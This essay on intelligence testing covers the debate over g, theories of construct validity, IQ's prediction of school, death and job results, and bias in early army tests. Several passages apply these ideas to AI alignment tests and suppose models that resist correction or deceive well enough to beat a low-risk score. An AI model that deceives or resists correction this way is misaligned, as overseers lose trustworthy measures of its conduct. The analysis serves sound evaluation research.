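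Direct attempts to find the executive processes have gone less well. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) reanalysed tasks that required people to suppress a response, switch between rules or clear outdated items from memory. The tasks seemed to have general processing speed in common, and it correlated moderately with fluid intelligence. A defender of *g* could cite this result as support, since speed is a single property that might affect every test. Conway and colleagues admit that their theory treated the executive system as a black box. They also note that standard attention tasks are often unreliable, so a failure to find the processes may mean only that the tasks measured them badly.

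None of these studies has identified the cause of the positive manifold. The most informative experiment would be to train one ability for a long time, with a randomly chosen control group, and see which others improve.

### Whether *g* is a thing

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a real object. He argued that they had calculated a number from a table of correlations and then talked about it as a thing in the head that people inherit in different amounts. He pointed out that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle had all risen over the same years. These would correlate strongly and yield an impressive general factor, but nobody would look for its cause. He also drew on Thurstone's rotations, arguing that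 *g* can't be a real object if it vanishes when an analyst turns the axes.

Jensen replied to Gould in a 1982 review that scientists constantly propose things they cannot observe, and that *g* was one such hypothetical construct. Carroll, who reviewed Gould's book in 1995, thought Gould had misunderstood factor analysis. Carroll saw a factor as a hypothesis about why people's scores differ, which researchers could check against new tests and samples.

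Gould's argument from rotation is his weakest. Rotating the axes can hide the general factor but can't remove the positive correlations, and when the separate factors are allowed to correlate, a general factor usually reappears above them. His turtle example is better, although its quantities rose together over time, whereas mental test scores correlate across people tested at about the same time. It still shows that a general factor can appear without a general cause. Van der Maas and colleagues showed the same for mental abilities 25 years later, with a model that has no such cause.

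Spearman himself saw the danger in 1904, when he wrote that "thingness" might be a crutch for popular thought but had "no place in strict natural science". He said that his common function might be a group of functions, and left the question of its nature for later. But he later suggested that *g* was a kind of mental energy, which is the sort of claim Gould had in mind.

Some of the dispute comes from using one name for two ideas. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish psychometric *g*, the factor that an analyst calculates, from psychological *g*, a real property of people that causes their scores. Almost everyone accepts psychometric *g*, but psychological *g* needs separate evidence. Researchers have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Jensen seems to have wavered. Van der Maas and colleagues note that he sometimes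 described *g* as a statistical construct that might not correspond to any one process, which is close to what Gould wanted him to admit.

### What a general factor can support

A general factor is a good summary of the correlations between tests. Twenty tests have 190 correlations, and if one factor fits, twenty loadings are enough to reproduce them. Psychologists can also use the factor to predict individual scores and outcomes outside the tests. By the loadings from Spearman's school, a boy whose *g* is one standard deviation above average should on average be 0.65 standard deviations above average in music. These predictions work equally well whether the cause is a single ability, shared bonds or abilities that help each other develop.

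Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of several abilities. A consumer price index is similar. People can learn a good deal from it about what they will pay, but it doesn't cause the price of bread, and changing the index wouldn't lower that price.

An index can also rise while its components become less correlated. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns*, a comparison of German-speaking samples from 2005 and 2024, reports higher scores on all six parts of an intelligence test. Over the same period, the share of variance explained by the general factor fell by about 4 to 7 percentage points. The weaker correlations suggest that at least some of the gains were in separate skills, which someone who saw only the higher totals might mistake for a gain in *g*.

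Researchers have also begun to look for general factors in the scores of AI models, as in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Someone will probably find one in alignment scores. If models that are more honest also tend to be better at refusing harmful requests and accepting correction, a developer could reasonably combine the three into one score and use it to predict how a similar model would do on a related test. But the developer could not conclude that a single mechanism produces all three. If the mechanisms are separate, training a model to be more honest might leave it just as willing to resist correction, even though honesty and accepting correction had gone together in every earlier model.

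## Construct validity: how to show what a test measures

A general factor shows that scores rise and fall together, but not what they measure. Boring's definition had let psychologists postpone that question, and for decades most of them answered it with a single correlation. In 1946 the American psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid "for anything with which it correlates". *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that this view prevailed for the first half of the century. By that rule, the gymnasium grade at Columbia was a valid test of scholarship because the two were correlated.

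Judging a test against a criterion causes little trouble when everyone accepts the criterion. An employer who wants fast assemblers can test the applicants, hire them and count what they produce. Nobody can count anxiety or intelligence like this. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because he straightened a crooked blotter. A tester might instead watch whether the patient counts the dots when copying a dotted figure. Neither is obviously the better sign of rigidity, so it would be arbitrary to call one the test and the other the criterion.

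### The committee behind the paper

The American Psychological Association set up a Committee on Test Standards in 1950, chaired by Lee Cronbach of the University of Illinois. The association's ethics committee had been writing a code of conduct and kept running into technical questions, such as whether a psychologist who unknowingly misuses a test has acted unethically.

*Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) examines an encounter between Cronbach and Gordon Allport, a former president of the association. An early draft of the committee's report had criticized Allport's Study of Values, a questionnaire intended to measure six attitudes. One was the "theoretical" value, the pursuit of truth. According to the draft, the items for this value stressed clear thinking and an interest in science, so someone who loved theory in history or law had no way to show it.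 Allport protested, and the criticism disappeared from the report. In 1955, Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up the underlying question of how anyone knows that such items measure a deep disposition.

Meehl came to construct validity through projective tests such as the Rorschach, in which a clinician interprets what people see in ink blots. He and a colleague, R. C. Challman, had to work out how the committee's proposals would apply to these tests. For many of the inner states that clinicians inferred, it was hard to find even a poor criterion to check the test against.

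The committee's 1954 recommendations separated four kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they correlate with one measured at about the same time. It has content validity if its items fairly sample a body of material the tester has defined, such as the words in a spelling course. Construct validity applies when there is no outcome or body of material that people accept as a full definition of what the test should measure.

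### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated construct validity with an invented test, X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But if she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, she has to address other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

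She therefore needs to spell out what else should be true of anxious people. Cronbach and Meehl called the resulting system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Some of its laws connect the construct to things people can observe, some connect it to other constructs, and some connect observations to one another. Part of the network for X might look like this:

| If X measures proneness to anxiety | Result |
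|---|---|
| High scorers should seem tense to people who live with them | X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness |
| Painful shocks should disrupt their thinking more | X correlates 0.55 with the disruption |
| They should score high on an existing anxiety scale | X correlates 0.68 with the Taylor scale |
| Patients with anxiety should score above other people | Averages fall from anxious patients to depressed ones, to normal people, to psychopaths |
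| Scores should have little to do with class or career aims | The correlations are negligible |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the rival explanation, since ambitious students ought to differ from others in their career aims. The researcher could also threaten students with losing money instead of failing an exam. X should still predict who sweats if it measures anxiety, but much less well if it measures academic ambition.

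None of these results is the criterion for anxiety, but together they support the interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to the same number of predictions about similar kinds. They also thought a correlation could be too high. An intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because children of the same age differ in intelligence.

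Testers can also use the network to overrule the criterion they began with. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer then proved more regular than touch, physicists explained why it worked, and nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl thought the same had happened with the Binet scale. Psychologists would have discarded it in 1905 if it had disagreed with teachers, but fifty years later, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement. This is a fair defence of the scale in 1955, but a weaker defence of Binet and Simon, who overruled Ernest's teacher before they had much of a network to rely on.

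### When a prediction fails

Suppose the researcher threatens students with losing money, and X does not predict who sweats. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations. X may not measure anxiety. The theory may be wrong, for example because anxiety about exams and anxiety about money are separate traits. Or the experiment may have been a poor test, perhaps because the students didn't believe the threat.

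She can't tell from the result alone which explanation is right. She has to consider how much other evidence supports the test and the theory, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that her choice is a gamble. If she divides anxiety into two traits, she must collect new data to test the revised theory, because she revised it to fit the old results. A school or clinic that only wants to use X should not use it after a sound negative result, whatever the test's author hopes to show later.

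This leaves a lot of room for excuses. Cronbach and Meehl's favourite example was the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. High scorers included hunters in Minnesota who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Supervisors judged nurses with high scores to be "not shy". Cronbach and Meehl argued that any clinician who knew the questionnaire would have guessed all this, although no single criterion covers both the hunters and the actors. They may have been right, but a trait broad enough to cover both might have accommodated many other results. Only predictions that could clearly have failed give a network much support, and when someone asked experts to predict the hunters' results, they named this scale, another one, or both.

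Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to estimate how valid a test is rather than declare it valid. They imagined a test of creativity, which they defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with success at an inventive laboratory problem, about 36 per cent may reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity then lies between 36 and 84 per cent. Even the lower figure is tentative, because the test and the laboratory problem could share something other than creativity.

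### Two traits and two methods

Two measures may correlate simply because someone collected them the same way. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which he thought was far too high to be true. A rater who likes a teacher tends to give them higher ratings on everything, a bias that psychologists call the halo effect.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect such effects. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate across methods (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). One of their examples came from a study of schoolchildren published in 1934. The values in brackets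 are reliabilities.

| | Courtesy, rated by peers | Honesty, rated by peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, rated by peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, rated by peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske checked four things in such a table. First, correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait should be well above zero, but here they are 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. Second, these correlations should exceed those between different traits measured by different methods, but peers' ratings of honesty correlate slightly more with the word test of courtesy (0.14) than with the word test of honesty. Third, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but those are higher,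 at 0.74 and 0.27. Fourth, the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used, but this table has only two traits, too few to check for a pattern.

The word test was unreliable, which explains part of the failure. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlations from 0.13 to 0.27 and from 0.12 to 0.22, but both are still far below 0.74.

A researcher who had only the peer ratings would have seen none of this. Suppose that honesty and courtesy are in fact unrelated, and that a rating depends on three independent things:

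rating = 0.4 × trait + 0.8 × halo + error

The trait then accounts for 0.4² = 16 per cent of the variance in each rating and the halo for 0.8² = 64 per cent. If the same classmates repeat their ratings with the same halo, the reliability is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, which looks excellent. Ratings of honesty and courtesy also correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the researcher might report a general factor of good character when she has actually measured how much the children liked one another. If she added an independent method that also had a loading of 0.4 on each trait, the two measures of honesty would correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and honesty measured by one method would not correlate with courtesy measured by the other.

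Intelligence ratings have the same weakness. In a study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence. The ratings correlated just as highly with an objective measure of effort, although the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10 with each other. Peers apparently rated people as more intelligent if they worked hard.

A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test included subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary, all with social content. These subtests correlated less with one another (0.23 to 0.31) than with ordinary tests of the same three skills (0.31 to 0.48), so the evidence for a separate social intelligence was very poor. Campbell and Fiske's best data came from ratings of 124 trainee psychologists. Trainees' ratings of their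 own assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings, which was higher than any correlation between assertiveness and the other four traits in the published extract.

A developer could build the same table for AI models by measuring each of two traits, honesty and acceptance of correction, with both a questionnaire and simulated office work. If the two questionnaire scores correlated at 0.8 across many models, but the questionnaire's honesty score correlated at only 0.1 with honesty in the simulated work, the questionnaire would mostly measure how models describe themselves.

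### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl explained how to gather evidence, but psychologists still disagreed about what the evidence should establish. Three later accounts give different answers, which are easier to compare using one example. Suppose a college uses an algebra test made up of long word problems to place students in remedial algebra or calculus.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions people take on them. On this view, construct validity includes content, criteria and consequences. Messick named two main threats to construct validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, as an algebra test without equations would, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, such as reading skill. If students end up in remedial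 algebra because they read English poorly, the harm counts against the test's validity. If the test correctly shows that some students know little algebra, and they resent the remedial class, Messick would call this a policy problem, not a measurement problem. *The History of Educational Measurement* (2026) links his emphasis on fairness and consequences to the social trends of the time, but only as speculation.

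Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that Messick uses "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. A score could measure algebra accurately and still be a bad basis for placing students, perhaps because the remedial class is useless. Messick answered such complaints by saying that value judgements were always present in testing and that his account only brings them into the open. That is true, but people can discuss values openly without making them part of validity. By Messick's own rule, bad consequences show invalidity only when they result from a defect in what the test measures. Bad consequences can therefore be a sign of such a defect, but the defect itself concerns what the score means, which is what Cizek wants "validity" to refer to.

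Michael Kane gave more practical advice in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. The tester writes out every step from the answers to the decision, then judges whether each is plausible. For the algebra test, the college must assume that the marking is accurate, that a student would do about as well on similar questions, that the score reflects the algebra needed in calculus, and that low scorers will benefit from the remedial course. Kane considers an interpretation valid if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence.

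A plausible, well-supported interpretation of a test can be false. Astronomers once had good evidence for planets that turned out not to exist, and testers could likewise have a good argument for a trait that nobody has. Kane's approach seems to make such a test valid until someone finds the mistake. A supporter can reply that testers can learn the truth only through evidence, and that a college has to place its students this year. This is a good reason to use Kane's method to decide whether to trust a test, but a test may not measure algebra even when the belief that it does is well supported.

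In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The algebra test is therefore valid for algebra if differences in algebra knowledge produce differences in scores. It may also be valid for reading. Whether the college should use the test is a separate question. In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had complained that theorists discussed how to investigate validity and how to use scores, but paid little attention to what it means for a test to be valid.

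| | What can be valid | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Messick | An interpretation of scores and the actions that follow from it | Evidence, theory and consequences support both |
| Kane | A stated interpretation or use | The argument for it is complete, coherent and plausible |
| Borsboom and colleagues | A test, as a measure of an attribute | The attribute exists, and its variation causes variation in scores |

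On the causal account, whether IQ tests are valid depends on how the dispute over *g* is resolved. If one general ability produces the correlations between mental tests, an IQ test can be a valid measure of it. If separate abilities help one another grow, as van der Maas and colleagues proposed, there is no general ability to cause the scores. An IQ test would then not be a valid measure of general intelligence, however well it predicted school marks.

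Kane objects that researchers in most areas lack the theory to support such causal claims. The validity of almost every psychological test would then be unknown, which is a problem for people who must decide whether to use one. Borsboom and colleagues can reply that ignorance about whether a test is valid doesn't change what validity is, just as a detective's lack of evidence doesn't change who committed the crime. This reply works, and Kane's method can still be used to weigh the evidence. A practical weakness of the causal account is that an attribute satisfies the definition even if it causes only 1 per cent of the variation in scores, so a user also needs to know how large its effect is.

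### The validation crisis

Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that psychologists adopted the term "construct validity" but rarely tested their measures for it. He cites a 2017 review of research practice that found reliability was often the only evidence for a measure. The most widely used measure of self-esteem is a ten-item questionnaire from 1965, and according to Schimmack, nobody has quantified its construct validity.

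His example of what a proper check can reveal concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listened and how organized they were, which clinicians count as separate symptoms. These are the averages of the correlations he reports:

| Ratings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same symptom, different raters | 0.42 |
| Different symptoms, different raters | 0.40 |
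| Different symptoms, same rater | 0.64 |

Fathers' ratings of how well a child listened correlated 0.436 with teachers' ratings of listening, and almost as highly (0.407) with teachers' ratings of how organized the child was. After allowing for error and for differences between raters, listening and organization correlated at 0.99, so the raters were evidently judging the same thing in both.

Schimmack wants researchers to measure each construct by at least three independent methods. With two, a correlation of 0.40 might mean that the construct accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in each measure, or for 64 per cent in one and 25 per cent in the other. A third method settles this, if the construct is the only thing the measures share. For listening, mothers and fathers correlated at 0.558, mothers and teachers at 0.450, and fathers and teachers at 0.436. By the same algebra as Spearman's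 loadings, the common factor's share of the variance in the mothers' ratings is

0.558 × 0.450 / 0.436 = 0.58

The share is 0.54 for fathers and 0.35 for teachers. The parents' figures are probably too high, since both parents see the child in the same home and talk to each other. Because the raters could not separate listening from being organized, the common factor is broader than listening.

From the few studies that used several methods, Schimmack estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid. He considers anything under 30 per cent inadequate for assessing individuals. These figures do not apply to intelligence tests, on which people have to solve problems rather than be rated. He also treats agreement between raters as evidence that they are right, though parents and teachers may share a prejudice about a child. Still, it is hard to dispute his main complaint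 that many psychologists report only that a scale is "valid", even though Cronbach and Meehl asked for estimates of validity in 1955.

### The professional Standards

The committee's 1954 recommendations grew into the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which is published by three American associations of psychologists, education researchers and measurement specialists. *History of the Standards* lists editions from 1966, 1974, 1985 and 1999, and another appeared in 2014. According to the course notes *Validity*, the 2014 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a stated use. This definition is close to Messick's and Kane's, and it does not require the attribute that the test is meant to measure to exist.

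The 2014 edition is still current. In June 2024 the three associations appointed a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to cover artificial intelligence and automation, and to address fairness throughout.

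The revisers have no settled theory of validity to work from. Cizek and Scott Marion debated validity at a public discussion in 2022. Marion wrote in the Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* (2022) that they had disagreed for years, particularly about the role of consequences. He also co-wrote the validity chapter in the field's main handbook, *Educational Measurement*, whose fifth edition NCME published in December 2025.

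## What intelligence scores predict

Psychologists who disagree about what makes a test valid can still check what its scores predict. Intelligence scores predict school results well and lifespan modestly. Psychologists still dispute how well the scores predict job performance, and the leading estimate has fallen by more than half since 1998.

### School results

The highest correlation comes from an English study, *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007), which compared more than 70,000 eleven-year-olds' scores on a reasoning test with their results at sixteen in the GCSEs, the national examinations. A general factor from the test correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the examinations. The test factor accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variance in mathematics results, 48 per cent in English and 18.1 per cent in art and design.

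Both factors are latent variables, so measurement error does not lower the 0.81 correlation. Intelligence tests correlate less strongly with school grades, at 0.54 across 240 samples with 105,185 participants, even after corrections for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. Grades probably depend more than national examinations do on steady work and the teacher's opinion of the pupil.

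A bet makes these figures easier to judge. Pick two pupils at random and bet that the one with the higher test score also has the better grades. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / 180°

where arcsin(*r*) is the angle whose sine is *r*. At *r* = 0 the bet is a coin toss. At 0.54 the higher scorer does better 68 per cent of the time, and at 0.81 it is 80 per cent. The formula also gives the share of pupils in the top half on the test who are in the top half for grades.

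Even the English result leaves much uncertain about individual pupils. Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) reports that 58 per cent of pupils with average *g* in the same study got at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C, so an average score hardly helped to predict whether a pupil would reach that target. Girls had no advantage in *g* at eleven but did better than boys in every subject except physics. Their verbal ability did not explain the difference, so something else not captured by *g* was raising their marks.

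### Deaths over sixty-eight years

On 4 June 1947, Scottish teachers gave the same 45-minute reasoning test to nearly every child in the country born in 1936. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) traced 65,765 of these children through official records to the end of 2015, by which time 25,979 had died. The paper reports hazard ratios, where 0.75 means that people who scored one standard deviation (about 15 points) higher died at three quarters of the rate of those with the lower score.

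| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for 15 more points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
| Cancers related to smoking | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 |

In *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017) found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for death from all causes when comparing people with others who scored 15 points lower. The risk fell across the whole range of scores, so a few very low scorers can't account for the result. If the ratio held throughout life, the higher scorer of two people 15 points apart would outlive the other in 56 per cent of cases (1 / (1 + 0.80)). A life insurer could make money from those odds, but they are of little use for predicting how long one person will live.

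Calvin and colleagues describe individual differences on this test as highly stable over a lifetime, so a child's rank at eleven is some guide to rank in old age. But even if scores at the two ages correlated at 0.7, the later scores of people who had tied at eleven would be spread about 71 per cent as widely as everyone's.

Poor children tend to score lower and die younger, so family background could explain part of the link. In a subsample of about 4,000, Calvin and colleagues adjusted for the father's occupation, overcrowding at home and absence from school. This weakened the associations by only 7 to 26 per cent, but the three measures are crude and incomplete, and better ones might have explained more.

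In a second Scottish group, smoking and adult social position accounted for 16 to 58 per cent of the link. This result is harder to interpret, because low scores may lead to early death through smoking and dangerous work. Adjusting for them would then remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### Job performance and range restriction

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) compared nineteen ways of choosing employees, including ability tests, interviews and handwriting analysis. It reported a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, which became the standard figure.

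The observed correlation was only 0.28. It came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US Employment Service test, and most of them measured performance by a supervisor's rating. Hunter had put the reliability of the ratings at 0.60, so correcting for attenuation gave 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36. A second correction, for range restriction, raised the correlation to 0.51.

Range restriction is the problem Wissler had at Columbia, where he could study only students who had already passed an entrance examination. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with performance among all applicants. It then accounts for 0.25 of the variance in performance, and other things account for 0.75. If an employer hires the top half of scorers, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.6 of its original size. The part of the variance that the test explains shrinks to 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09, while the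 other 0.75 stays the same. Among the people hired, the correlation is therefore

√(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.75)) = 0.33

An employer who hires only people with high test scores turns away the people whose poor work would have shown that the test works. A developer who releases only AI models with high alignment scores would have the same problem. Among the released models, the scores might hardly correlate with misconduct, even if the developer had used the test to hold back the worst models.

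To undo the effect, a researcher needs to know how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among employees. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs as a substitute. The standard deviation of the pooled scores was about 1.5 times as large as in a single job. At a correlation of 0.36, the test explains 0.13 of the variance and leaves 0.87 unexplained. Multiplying the explained part by 1.5² gives 0.29, so the corrected correlation is √(0.29 / (0.29 + 0.87)) = 0.50, close to the published figure.

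*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that Hunter's ratio of 1.5 was implausible, because the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. If they had hired the best 30 per cent of applicants on an interview that correlated at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores would have fallen only to 0.90 of its original value. A ratio of 1.5 would have required a selection method that correlated at 0.8 or more with the test. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction, added studies that Hunter had not used, and estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31, which ranked ability tests below structured interviews.

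Defenders of the old figure answered that missing data about applicants is not evidence that the range of scores was unrestricted. Employees' scores can also become more alike after hiring, when poor workers leave and good ones get promoted. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that ability matters more in complex jobs, and that the 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity while the new estimate mixed all levels. But the mix of jobs explains little of the gap, because including every job in the older studies lowers the figure before any range correction only from 0.36 to 0.32.

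Evidence on how widely the scores varied is more useful. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reported in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that a newer set of studies of the same test, with about 38,000 people, implied a standard deviation only 6 per cent larger among applicants than among employees. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) had gone back to the original technical reports in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, and their figures imply a difference of about 16 per cent. Replacing Hunter's 50 per cent with these values raises 0.36 to 0.38 and 0.41 respectively. The 0.51 was almost certainly too high, and 0.31, which makes no allowance for restriction, is probably a little low.

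A later estimate is lower still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The observed correlation was 0.16, and the corrected correlation was 0.22.

| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 67% |
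| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 57% |

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking of selection methods "flawed and misleading", because range restriction may affect some methods more than others. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) agree with them in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

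The disagreement is partly about what counts as performance. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, recalculated older data in which ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks. They think ratings miss much of what workers know and can do. Sackett and colleagues accept that their estimate applies only to ratings, but note that a hands-on test may show a worker's best effort rather than an ordinary day's work. An employer may reasonably care about either, so no single correlation describes how intelligence relates to job performance.

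### Other sources of the correlations

A test can predict an outcome because both require the same knowledge. Children who know many words and can do arithmetic will score well on most intelligence tests and also in English and mathematics. Psychologists have put the overlap between intelligence tests and school achievement tests at 90 per cent or more. Binet also checked his tests against teachers' judgements, so it is unsurprising that later tests based on his predict school results. A reasoning test has no such overlap with death, so the Scottish findings are more impressive than a 56 per cent chance makes them sound.

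Institutions can also make a test predictive by acting on its scores. A school might give its pupils a test on which scores are pure luck, then put the top half in a class with much better teaching. If the better class adds 10 points to a pupil's final mark, and marks within each class have a standard deviation of 10, the random scores will correlate with final marks at about 0.36, the same as Hunter's figure before he corrected for range restriction. This problem is fairly unlikely to affect his data, because the employers had not used the scores. It is more likely to affect the Scottish data, since Calvin and colleagues note that some schools chose pupils by ability. A company that monitored low-scoring AI models more closely would likewise find more misconduct in them, and might mistake this for evidence that its alignment test works.

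Schooling raises IQ scores. People with more education have higher IQs, but this could be because clever pupils stay in school longer. Researchers can separate the two explanations when something unrelated to ability, such as a law raising the leaving age, gives some children more schooling. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, which found that each year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points and that the effect lasts through life. At 5 points a year, three extra years would add 15 points, or one standard deviation.

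This complicates the English result but doesn't overturn it. The children took the test five years before their examinations, so the examination courses could not have raised their test scores. But by the age of eleven they had already spent years in school. If some had gone to better primary schools and then to better secondary schools, good teaching would have raised both their test scores and their examination results.

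### From prediction to meaning

Intelligence scores predict success at school and at work, where intelligence should help, but this does not show that they measure intelligence, because too many other measures would pass the same test. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that reaction time on a button-pressing task predicts death about as well as an IQ test does. Yet Wissler found that reaction time was useless for predicting marks, so the two measures can hardly be interchangeable. Reasoning scores also predict marksmanship, which nobody thinks they measure. Cucina and Hayes cite a study of 14,892 people in which the scores correlated at 0.27 with accuracy in firing a handgun at a stationary target.

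A test that mixes different traits can predict an outcome better than a test of one trait, even though its score is harder to interpret. Suppose vocabulary and diligence are unrelated, and each correlates at 0.40 with school grades. A test that gives them equal weight will correlate with grades at (0.40 + 0.40) / √2 = 0.57, which is higher than either part alone and slightly higher than the 0.54 for intelligence tests. But a lazy pupil with a large vocabulary and a diligent pupil with a small one could get the same score, and it would be wrong to call them equally intelligent. A college that only wants students who get good grades should still prefer the mixed test. *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis of American data from the 1960s in which general mental ability and conscientiousness together predicted college grades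 best.

The pattern of correlations is better evidence of what the tests measure than the size of any one correlation. The general factor explains three times as much of the variance in mathematics as in art, and ability predicts hands-on tests of a job better than it predicts a supervisor's opinion of the worker. Both results make sense if the tests measure an ability to reason and learn. But the results fit a set of separate abilities just as well as a single general one, so they don't settle the dispute over *g*.

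A school that uses scores to decide which pupils need help can often ignore that dispute, as long as the scores keep predicting grades. The meaning of a score matters more when circumstances change. If parents start paying for vocabulary lessons, scores on the mixed test will rise even though pupils are no more diligent, and a given score will no longer predict the same grades. A measure of AI alignment could fail in the same way, with worse consequences. Suppose that both honest models and models too clumsy to deceive anyone received low-risk scores. The scores might predict good conduct very well until a developer built a dishonest model that was better at deception.

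## Cultural bias and the tests for it

A test can predict well for people in general and still mislead about some of them. If its questions assume knowledge that one group has had less chance to learn, members of that group will score below their real ability. Psychologists began comparing nations and races by their test scores well before they could check for this bias.

### The army tests and immigration

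The US Army's written test, Alpha, asked recruits whether Crisco, a cooking fat, was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. A man who had never come across Crisco could not work out the answer by reasoning. Examiners explained Beta, the test for men who could not read English, mostly by mime. But one part still required familiarity with particular objects, because the men had to draw what was missing from pictures, such as the horn of a phonograph.

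In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould criticised the picture-completion part of the Army Beta test for "blatant cultural biases". *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) defends it, estimating that 60 to 65 per cent of the 483,469 men who took Beta were not immigrants and arguing that a farm labourer would easily notice a pig without a tail. Men who had failed Alpha, the written test, often did much better on Beta, so Beta reduced the handicap of not reading English, but that doesn't show that an immigrant and an American of equal ability would have got the same score.

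The results had little effect within the army, which discharged 0.5 per cent of the men it tested, none of them solely because of a score. They did more harm after the war, when Carl Brigham reanalysed them in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). Brigham was a young Princeton psychologist who later developed the SAT, the American college entrance test. He ranked "Nordic" Europeans above "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" ones and put Black Americans last. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) quotes Brigham's warning that racial mixing in America was "infinitely worse" than anything a European country faced.

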